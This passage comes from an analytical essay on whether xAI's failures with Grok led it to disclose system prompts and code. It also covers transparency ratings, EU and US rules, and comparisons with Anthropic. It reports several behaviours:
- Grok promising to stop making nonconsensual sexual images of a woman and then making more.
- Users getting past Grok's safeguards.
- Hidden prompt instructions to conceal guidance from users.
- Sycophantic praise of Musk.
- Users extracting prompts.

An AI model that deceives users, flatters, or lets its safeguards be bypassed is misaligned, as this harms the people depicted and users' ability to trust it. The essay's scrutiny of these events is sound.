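xAI is not known to have published revised instructions either. It had last updated the repository on November 18, more than a month before the wave of requests. Yet it clearly changed something in the product. On January 9 it restricted the bot's image replies on X to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing, though some users could still make such images afterward. The company might have done this by editing a prompt, adding a filter or removing a feature, and the repository gave no clue which.

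Questioning Grok did not reliably show how it would behave. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told PBS that the bot had confirmed she did not consent and said it would stop producing images of her. It then produced more images, and more explicit ones. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, had the impression that the company was gradually adding safeguards under public and regulatory pressure. But when PBS asked how users were getting past Grok's safety systems, she said she had no "visibility into what Grok's internal safety systems are".

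## How transparency ratings and government rules treat published prompts

A customer or legislator who wants to know how open xAI is will more likely look up a rating than read Grok's commit history. Two groups that rate AI companies have given xAI credit for publishing its prompts. Both worked from what xAI had made public, and neither reported comparing the repository with the text Grok was actually receiving.

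### The Future of Life Institute's three entries

In July and November 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with publishing Grok's prompts. Both entries misdate the February 2025 incident by a year, although the July entry links to a Fortune article from that February.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives the correct date. Under its definition of full transparency about prompts, a company publishes the very prompts its live products run on, along with a record of past versions and an account of how it reached its main design choices and why. By that standard, xAI's record is mixed. The commits provide a version history up to November 2025, and a few of them came with reasons. But in July 2025 the @grok bot was using lines that had never been in the repository, so the published prompts were not the exact ones in use.

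The 2026 entry on xAI's prompts doesn't mention this. It covers the incidents of February and May 2025 but not July. The institute did note a similar gap for Anthropic, the only other company of the nine to get any credit for its prompts. Citing Willison, it said that Anthropic's published prompts lack the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

The institute also repeated its November claim that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, a few lines above a note that reads "Last updated: December 2025". The September 2026 copy of xAI's GitHub page dates the last update to November 18 instead. Whichever date is right, xAI had posted nothing for at least five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and had released two new versions of Grok in that time.

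xAI's grades were low despite this favorable entry. A panel of seven experts gave the company a D for information sharing and an F overall, down from a D in the previous edition. Its rank fell from fourth to seventh. The panelists graded whole subject areas and chose their own weights, so the grades don't show how much the published prompts counted.

### One of xAI's fourteen points

Stanford's rating is easier to analyze because each item has its own score. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. xAI scored 14 and tied for last place with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The average was about 41, and IBM led with 95.

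The index team asked companies to report on their own practices. It had no report from xAI, so it compiled one from public information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists xAI's model as Grok 3, which xAI had replaced as its main model in July.

xAI earned one of its 14 points in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* for disclosing its system prompt. Without that point, it would have been alone in last place. The criterion reads: "Is the default system prompt for at least one distribution channel disclosed?" The scoring notes also require "the verbatim text of the full system prompt" and an explanation of the context in which the company uses it. The report links to the repository and gives a one-line reason for awarding the point: "xAI's repository of system prompts suffices".

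xAI could have met the "at least one" requirement and earned the point by publishing only the chat app's prompt, and nothing for the bot that had caused both scandals. The demand for the full text is stricter, and xAI may not have met it, because its templates have fields, such as dynamic_prompt, whose contents outsiders can't see.

Under a yes-or-no score, a company also gets the same point for a file it updates every day as for one it abandoned months ago, as long as the file is online when the team checks. That is reasonable in an index that covers a hundred subjects, from water use to whistleblower policies, but the point shows only that the company published the file.

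Some other scores also depended on fine judgments. In a draft of its risk policy, xAI listed safeguards it might use, such as training Grok to refuse certain requests and filtering its output. Stanford's team gave xAI a point for this list under the indicator on protecting its own products. The team gave no point under the indicator on safeguards added in post-training because the draft applied only to future models.

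The 86 points xAI missed are more informative than the one it got for its prompts. Stanford CRFM found no information from xAI about:

- where its training data came from
- what instructions it gave the people who produced training data
- what stages of training Grok went through
- whether any internal or external body reviews a model before release

Any of these could affect Grok's politics as much as a system prompt does, and for longer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* places xAI's total score among the lowest in the index's history. Some of xAI's zeros may reflect indifference to the index rather than deliberate concealment, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

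### What Europe asks for

Rating organizations can lower a company's grade when it stops publishing its system prompts, but they can't force it to resume, as a government can. The European Union comes closest to requiring companies to disclose system prompts, through a code of practice that helps them comply with its AI Act.

Measure 7.1 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, requires a company that signs to describe in a Model Report how it intends its model to operate. The description must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt. Besides the prompt, this covers most of a model spec, and xAI has published no detailed spec. But the report goes to the EU's AI Office, and Measure 7.1 doesn't require the company to show it to anyone else.

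xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Measure 7.1 is in that chapter, so xAI has accepted it. The public can't see whether xAI has given the AI Office Grok's prompts.

The code is not legally binding, but the AI Act is. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can use the code to show that they comply until official standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. A signatory that left out its prompt wouldn't automatically be breaking the law, but it would need another way to show that it complied.

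Measure 7.1 also fits Grok awkwardly. It refers to "the system prompt", but Grok has several. And a report about a model is a slow way to track a text that xAI was editing every few days in July 2025.

The code's rules on serious incidents might have been more useful that month. Signatories must report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. That would cover much of what xAI left out of its July apology. But it is unclear whether hateful posts would count as a serious incident. They almost certainly wouldn't trigger the reporting rules in two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, those laws cover four events: harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control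 that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

### System prompts in federal contracts

The US government has addressed system prompts through its rules for buying AI. On July 23, 2025, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

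Vought divided the information that agencies can request into two tiers. For every language model, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. System prompts are in the second, "enhanced" tier, which an agency may request if it needs more assurance for a particular purpose. Vought singled out instructions on what a model should do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation, a description that fits xAI's July 2025 instruction on media bias quite well.

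An exception in the neutrality rule could benefit developers that publish their prompts. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Vought did not define that phrase. xAI could argue that its instruction to assume media bias qualified because anyone could read it on GitHub. An agency could reply that the instruction also told Grok not to mention the assumption to the user, and that hardly anyone checks GitHub before using a chatbot.

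Individual agencies have since begun to turn the guidance into contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause for many of the department's contracts involving AI. On request, a contractor must provide enough information to describe the system prompts that materially affect a model's behavior, which may be less than the prompts' text. The contractor must also give advance notice of material changes to things such as safety policies and content moderation settings. The list doesn't name system prompts, so a contractor could argue that an edit to one doesn't count. But the department can withhold payment or end the contract if a contractor breaks the rules, a power that readers of xAI's repository don't have.

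The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, proposed different terms in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mentions system prompts only in a list of data that belongs to the government, meaning prompts written by agencies or by contractors for them. A company might still have to supply its own prompt under a broader duty to provide existing documents about how its system makes decisions. GSA published a revised version in June after industry objected. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the revision would not require contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. A company might well claim its system prompt as a trade secret. GSA accepted comments on the revised version until August 3.

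| Arrangement | What the company provides | Who sees it | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's promise of May 2025 | Grok's system prompts | Anyone | Every change, with no deadline |
| EU Measure 7.1 | The system prompt and a description of intended behavior | The EU's AI Office | Not part of this measure |
| Vought's guidance | System prompts, if an agency asks | The agency | At the agency's discretion |
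| Department of Energy clause | Enough information to describe the prompts, on request | The department | In advance, for certain material changes |
| GSA's March draft | Existing documents about the system, on request | The government, in confidence | Within seven days of finding a change that adds bias or weakens safeguards |

As written, xAI's voluntary promise is the most generous of the five and the only one that gives the public a right to see anything, though nobody can enforce that right.

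None of the notice rules would have helped much in July 2025. A company can't give advance warning of a change it doesn't know it is making, and seven days is far longer than the 16 hours the failure lasted. Hickok (2026) instead criticizes Vought's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

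### Questions from Congress

Congress could turn some of this into law, but so far its members have mostly asked xAI questions. In the July 21, 2025 letter posted on a U.S. Senate website, a group of them asked what xAI did to keep antisemitic material out of its training data. They also asked whether its tests before each update covered antisemitism and violence against Jews, and why xAI had gone ahead with the May and July updates if those tests had turned up warning signs.

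The lawmakers asked whether xAI planned any version of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" version, in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". Within a month, the prompt for Grok's conspiracist persona had leaked through Grok's website.

They asked about the checks on prompt changes that xAI had promised in May, but not about its promise to publish the prompts. They missed an opportunity, because only xAI could explain why the lines it blamed had never been in the repository, or when it had last used them. xAI is not publicly known to have answered this letter. Lily Lim's August reply went to the House members who had written separately. xAI did not have to answer, because a letter from individual members has no legal force.

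### The case for a legal duty

The AI Futures Project wants governments to consider requiring AI companies to publish their model specs as well as their system prompts. The group argues that because changing the prompt is the quickest way to tilt a chatbot's answers, everyone should be able to see such changes and judge whoever made them.

The group also supports its case with examples other than Grok. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and brown Vikings and Nazi soldiers, which the essay traces to a line in its prompt about showing different ethnicities and not revealing that guideline. Another example is a hypothetical chatbot that responds to a sad user by recommending a particular company's drug. The group worries that, in the long run, a few executives could instruct very powerful AI systems to obey them personally, and it wants outsiders to have a chance to object first.

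It also argues that such a law in any large market could force openness worldwide, because a company is unlikely to keep one prompt public in one country and secret elsewhere. That would give some influence to governments that have no major AI companies of their own. The argument is plausible if a company uses the same prompt everywhere, but weaker if it can write a separate prompt for each country, which is much cheaper than training a separate model.

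The group argues that ordinary corporate law and whistleblowers deter companies from telling outright lies about their prompts. It bases this on a comparison with other industries, where companies can lie about car emissions or the calories in a cookie but mostly don't. If a chief executive published one spec and secretly trained the model on another, an employee could report it for a reward, and the company would face at least a charge of securities fraud.

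Neither of the known problems with xAI's repository was clearly a fraud of that kind. If the old instructions came back by accident in July 2025, as xAI maintains, nobody had lied, and a whistleblower would have had no secret to report until Grok was already praising Hitler. A law against false statements would have given xAI little reason to look for the gap unless it also made the company responsible for checking.

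The group's reply is less convincing for the lapse after November 2025, when xAI stopped posting prompts. xAI may have meant its promise in May, and breaking it later was not necessarily a lie. The strongest complaint would be that the page's description makes the files look current, but xAI could say that anyone can see how old they are from the commit history. The group's premise also weakens its reply, because if explicit lies are punished more harshly than silence, a company that finds publishing inconvenient does best to stop.

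A law requiring publication could deal with the lapse, because failing to publish would be a violation whatever the company intended. The law would need a deadline for posting each edit and a penalty that doesn't depend on proving deceit. It would also have to cover the complete text the model receives, not just the template.

### Reasons to keep a prompt secret

Some instructions are dangerous to publish. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a spec that lists the most secret bomb-making techniques so that the model will avoid them. The group would let a company redact such a passage if the company explained what was missing and why readers should trust the redaction, for instance because outside experts had reviewed the text.

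Less dramatic instructions can also help people misuse a chatbot. Someone who knows which words Grok shouldn't treat as signs that a person is underage can use those words in a request, so a developer can reasonably prefer not to publish that instruction.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep prompts private. A competitor can quickly copy a published prompt that may have taken weeks of testing. This matters more for a coding tool, whose instructions help make the product work, than for a paragraph about subscription plans. Companies that test several versions on different users at once would also have to publish and explain experiments that they drop within days. Staff who know that reporters will read every line might start writing for them instead of the model.

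xAI has given similar grounds for withholding other material. In the draft risk policy that Stanford CRFM quotes, it reserved the right to redact its safety publications to protect "public safety, national security, and our intellectual property". It said it might give full versions to qualified outside testers or government agencies.

These drawbacks are real, but secrecy often fails to prevent them, because users extract prompts, websites leak them, and collectors share copies. The objections are also weaker for some lines than for others. An instruction to assume that the media are biased is no help to a bomb maker and has little value to a competitor, but the person reading Grok's answer has an obvious interest in knowing about it. The case for secrecy is therefore weakest for political instructions, and a company could publish them even if it redacted its safety rules.

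Filing prompts confidentially with a regulator, as in the EU, avoids most of these problems. The regulator could also demand the complete text, including parts that a company would never put on GitHub. But outside readers could no longer help spot problems. Lucas Hansen, who had no official role, pointed out the instruction on media bias while it was still in use. With a confidential filing, someone at the regulator would have had to open the right file that week and see that the change mattered.

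## Whether failure caused the disclosure

No law required xAI to publish Grok's prompts in May 2025. The company promised to do so the day after the South Africa replies, which suggests that the failure led to the disclosure but doesn't establish it. xAI had published no prompts after a smaller prompt scandal in February. A competitor had also been posting its chatbot's prompts since the previous summer, without any scandal beforehand.

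### A line about Musk and Trump

On the weekend of February 22, 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, a user asked the chatbot who spread the most disinformation on X and then demanded to see its instructions. Grok replied that it had been told to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Al-Sibai reported in *Get Grokked*.

Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, quickly confirmed the change. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that Musk had no part in it, that xAI had undone the edit as soon as people pointed it out, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot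 to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI's review before a larger update had missed the line. If so, xAI knew that its review could miss a political instruction, and three months later someone bypassed the review altogether.

The public learned more about this fault than about the one in May. People had seen the offending words, had the company's confirmation and knew roughly who was responsible.

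Babuschkin saw the episode as a success. He wrote that "the system is working as it should" and that he was glad xAI was keeping its prompts open. In a reply to a critic of the same edit, he said that xAI chose not to protect its prompts. That remark has since been deleted, but Willison preserved it.

xAI was less open about Grok's prompt in February than in May, since users had to ask Grok for its instructions and trust the answer. The February prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a way to keep Grok from accidentally including its instructions in ordinary replies. His explanation is plausible, since the chat template xAI published in May allowed Grok to disclose its instructions to anyone who explicitly asked. Still, xAI could have posted the prompt in February if it had wanted people to read it.

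### What May added

xAI has not explained why the first failure produced no repository and the second did. One likely reason is that users had caught the February edit by asking Grok, so Babuschkin could argue that the existing arrangement worked. In May, xAI never confirmed the text that Grok recited, so asking the chatbot had settled nothing. Official files were a sensible answer to that problem, even though xAI left out the one instruction everybody wanted to see.

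The May failure was also far more public. The February line affected what Grok told people who asked about misinformation, while in May the @grok bot replied to posts about baseball and television with paragraphs about South Africa. It was also the second time in three months that xAI had blamed an unapproved prompt change. Blaming an employee unfamiliar with the company's culture is reasonable after one incident but less convincing after a second.

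Publishing the prompts in May changed xAI's practice more than its attitude toward disclosure. Readers got an official text instead of a chatbot's recitation, a dated history of edits, and the separate prompt for the @grok bot. xAI gave up little secrecy by publishing, because users had been extracting Grok's prompts for months.

OpenAI shows that a company can keep tolerating prompt extraction without publishing its prompts. In July 2025, Willison got the prompt for ChatGPT's new study mode by asking for it, and several approaches gave the same text. He observed that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to stop people from doing this. Two weeks later, he found signs of a hidden prompt in OpenAI's developer API and wished OpenAI would document it officially. xAI might also have kept tolerating extraction if nothing had gone wrong in May.

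### Anthropic published first

Anthropic posted the prompts for its Claude chat apps on August 26, 2024, almost nine months before xAI opened the repository. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, reports that the release covered three models and that Anthropic promised to add future changes. xAI was therefore not the first major AI company to publish its prompts. Slashdot's *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick* quotes the TechCrunch reporter Kyle Wiggers, who called Anthropic's changelogs "the first of their kind from a major AI vendor".

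Anthropic published Claude's system prompts without a scandal comparable to xAI's. Its researcher Amanda Askell had shared a Claude 3 prompt on X that March, when companies usually treated prompts as trade secrets, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce*. When Alex Albert of Anthropic announced the new page in August, he gave no reason for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior*. Wiggers thought the company was pressuring its competitors to do the same. If he was right, xAI may have been responding partly to a rival's example in May 2025, and the failure may have affected only when it published.

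A company can also fail publicly without then publishing its system prompts. If Willison was right in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing its chat prompts, Google did not start publishing its own after Gemini's failure with pictures of Vikings in 2024.

Anthropic has kept updating its archive, which by that April had entries from July 2024 onward, including changes to the prompts of models already in use. For example, on November 19, 2025, the day after the last known update to xAI's repository, Anthropic added a passage about rude users to the prompts of two existing models. The archive is less convenient than xAI's repository because it is a web page without commits. To make versions easier to compare, Willison had an AI tool split the page into files and invent commit dates for them.

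Anthropic's disclosure has gaps beyond the missing tool descriptions. The company released two major features in 2025 with so little documentation that Willison had to reverse-engineer them.

### Grok's praise for Musk

On November 20, 2025, two days after the last recorded update to the repository, reporters were writing about a new fault in Grok. The @grok bot had begun to rank Musk above nearly everyone at almost any activity. Its replies rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and picked him over the quarterback Peyton Manning in a hypothetical draft.

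TechCrunch's *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) describes a reporter's attempt to find the limits of Grok's preference for Musk. Asked who should bat in a decisive moment, Grok chose Musk over the baseball star Kyle Schwarber and several other excellent hitters, though not over Ohtani. It then chose Schwarber over Mark Zuckerberg. A chatbot that only flattered technology executives would presumably have favored Zuckerberg too, so the reporter suspected that Grok had an instruction about Musk in particular.

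Published prompts are supposed to settle suspicions like this one, and reporters did check them. xAI's last known update to the repository had come about three days earlier, according to The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. The additions included a ban on "snarky one-liners" and an instruction not to base replies on beliefs stated by Musk, xAI or earlier Grok posts. Nothing in the update clearly explained the praise, and the line about Musk should have made Grok less deferential to him.

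TechCrunch reported, by contrast, that Grok 4's public prompt did not mention Musk by name. The two outlets had probably read different files, one for the chat assistant and one for the bot. TechCrunch also found that the note xAI had added in July, promising "a fix to the underlying model", was still in the prompt four months later.

The Verge's reporter also put the LeBron James comparison to the private Grok chatbot, which answered that James had the better physique. One question is weak evidence. But if both products used the same model, the difference suggests a cause specific to the public bot, such as its prompt, its search results or the threads it reads, though only xAI could identify which.

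xAI did not explain. Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "saying absurdly positive things about me", and many of the posts disappeared. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions were perfectly straightforward. When Engadget sent xAI a list of questions, including one about the deletions, the company answered, "Legacy Media Lies." No known update to the repository followed. The image scandal a month later, which was much more serious, didn't produce one either.

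### The code behind Grok Build

A failure did lead to a large disclosure in July 2026, but it concerned Grok Build, a coding tool that developers run on their own computers. An independent researcher intercepted what the tool sent to xAI and published the results in cereblab's *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026).

In its main test, cereblab hid a file with a unique marker in a software project, told Grok Build to reply "OK" without opening any files, and recorded the traffic. The program uploaded the entire project anyway, including its edit history, and cereblab recovered the marked file from the recording. In a test on a 12-gigabyte project, the program had sent about 5 gigabytes to xAI's cloud storage when cereblab stopped recording, while the exchange with the model had taken only 192 kilobytes. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting made no difference. cereblab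 said that none of this proves xAI trained its models on the files.

According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*, xAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code. The analysis came out on July 12, and Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that the uploads appeared to stop shortly afterward without users installing anything. On July 13 Musk promised to delete everything the company had collected.

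xAI released the source code two days later. Gergely, in *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, gives part of the credit to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had publicly called the uploads "concerning". OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, was already open source, so anyone could check it for hidden uploads. Within hours, Musk committed to open-sourcing xAI's tool too. This looks more like matching a competitor under pressure than acting on a principle xAI already held about its coding tools.

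The release included Grok Build's prompts, but they had nothing to do with the fault, because the uploads ran separately from the model. The uploads continued even after cereblab's free account had reached its limit and the model had stopped answering. The code was more useful, because Willison found remnants of the upload system in it, including a function that now only returned an error (*xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, 2026).

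The released code confirmed an upload mechanism that cereblab had already demonstrated. It did not show who had added the uploads, when or why, because the 844,530 lines came without their edit history. Musk's stated reason was that retaining some data helps with debugging. Gergely objected that a project's edit history and password files are no use for debugging, and Willison had seen no official explanation for uploading everything.

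The code also cannot show what happened to the files on xAI's servers. Axios noted that customers had no clear way to verify the deletion. cereblab tested the new privacy command and found that it controlled how long xAI kept data, not what the program sent.

This was a better disclosure than the prompt repository in one respect, because a developer can build Grok Build from the published code and run it without having to trust xAI that the code matches the program. No outsider can do that with the @grok bot. The process didn't work smoothly at first, and an engineer whom Gergely quotes got more than 190 errors when compiling the program's tests. People who install the ready-made version still have to trust xAI, and according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the company only "periodically" copies the code over from its internal codebase.

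In May and July 2025, xAI published Grok's system prompts only after it had fixed the faults. Readers had to learn about the faults from what the company chose to disclose in its statements or from what outsiders had found.

### Two other public records

Musk had promised this kind of openness before xAI existed. In 2023, soon after buying Twitter, he published code from its recommendation algorithm on GitHub and promised to keep it current, according to Social Media Today. The technology executive Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the release was "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". TechSpot's *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days* found no meaningful update in the next three years. That may be slightly harsh, since Bekavac and Mayer audited a 2025 version, although that version contained material left over from 2023.

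Musk tried again on January 10, 2026, promising all the code within seven days and then a new release every four weeks "with comprehensive developer notes" (PPC Land, 2026). The code appeared about ten days later under xAI's GitHub account. X was then facing a transparency fine and controversy over Grok's images, according to *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*, so bad press may have played a part here too.

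Musk conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" but wrote that people could at least watch the company improve it in real time. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and worried that it gave people a false sense that they could use it to audit X.

BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* found that the X algorithm's repository still had only its first commit four months after the pledge, when it should have had about four updates. But the September 2026 copy of xAI's GitHub page dates the latest updates to both the algorithm and Grok Build to September 10. So xAI can return to a neglected project, though it had not returned to the prompts.

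Grokipedia is a useful comparison because no failure prompted its openness. xAI launched this machine-written encyclopedia in October 2025 with a public log on each article, where readers could suggest edits and see whether Grok had accepted them. The median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. The decisions stopped around April 24, 2026, and xAI made no announcement.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with more than 225,000 suggested edits. They found no decisions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions waiting for review. To check whether only the queue had frozen, they compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after April 24 and found that none had changed. One contributor had submitted more than 8,000 corrections, and no person or system was reviewing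 them anymore. DiResta and Robertson don't know whether xAI is preparing a big revision or has given up on the project.

The log had also become an unreliable record of past edits. After a mass rewrite in March, it relabeled many accepted edits as rejected, though some still seemed to be in the articles. The prompt repository has remained more reliable in this respect. Its files are old, but its commits still show what xAI posted in 2025.

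### Three readings

There are at least three ways to explain how failure and disclosure are connected at xAI, and they lead to different expectations:

| Reading | Before a failure | Soon after a failure | Once attention has moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure changed xAI's practice | Little openness | New disclosure | Regular updates, including for new products |
| xAI was answering bad press | Little openness | Disclosure while the criticism lasts | Updates stop |
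| xAI already liked openness, and failures triggered it | Openness in some form | Disclosure that extends what exists | Further disclosures without a scandal |

In the autumn of 2025, the evidence seemed to support the first reading, that xAI had changed its practice. xAI had explained some of its July edits, added files for Grok 4 and the developer API, and updated the repository in September and November, when no known scandal was forcing it to. A company that cared only about headlines could have stopped in August. But xAI then released at least five more versions of Grok without a known update to the repository. Because the known updates stopped after six months, it is hard to tell whether xAI changed its practice or only reacted temporarily to the failures.

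The second reading fits the timing in May 2025 and again with Grok Build, when xAI published the source code three days after the exposure. It doesn't explain why xAI published no repository after the bad press in February, or no new prompts after the image scandal, which drew far worse press and pressure from regulators.

Perhaps xAI publishes when it is accused of hiding something and publication is the obvious reply. That would explain the South Africa instruction and the secret uploads. It would not apply to the image scandal, where people could see what Grok was doing and wanted it to stop. The praise for Musk fits less well, because reporters did suspect a hidden instruction. xAI could have pointed them to its two-day-old update, but it insulted them instead.

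Babuschkin's remark is the best evidence for the third reading, since he made it almost three months before the repository existed. The 2024 release of the Grok-1 model and Grokipedia's edit log also fit, because no comparable failure came before either. However, someone deleted the remark, and the February prompt included an instruction never to display that prompt. A company with a settled preference for openness would also have had little reason to withhold the South Africa instruction, or to let the files go out of date when posting a new prompt takes minutes.

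A weaker version of the third reading fits the evidence better. Musk's companies may like making things public but dislike the routine work of keeping them current. That would explain the long gaps between updates to the published algorithm, the unannounced halt in Grokipedia's log, and the outdated prompts. It would also make the lapse after November 2025 poor evidence that the May promise was cynical, since Grokipedia's log was neglected too, and it wasn't published as an apology.

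On this view, xAI was already willing to disclose its prompts in February, and the failure in May gave it a reason to publish them as files. Of the three readings, a lasting change of practice has the least support. The other two are compatible, and much of the evidence fits both.

The evidence comes from about half a dozen failures at one company, all involving the same owner. Reporters also tend to ignore disclosures that don't follow a scandal, so the link between failure and openness may look stronger than it is. Anthropic and Google show that a company can publish without a scandal, or have a scandal and not publish, but two cases are too few to estimate how much a scandal raises the odds of publication.

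xAI's internal records could settle more than another comparison would. If its staff had drafted a plan for the repository in March or April 2025, the South Africa replies only hurried it along. If nobody had proposed one before the night of May 14, the failure deserves most of the credit.
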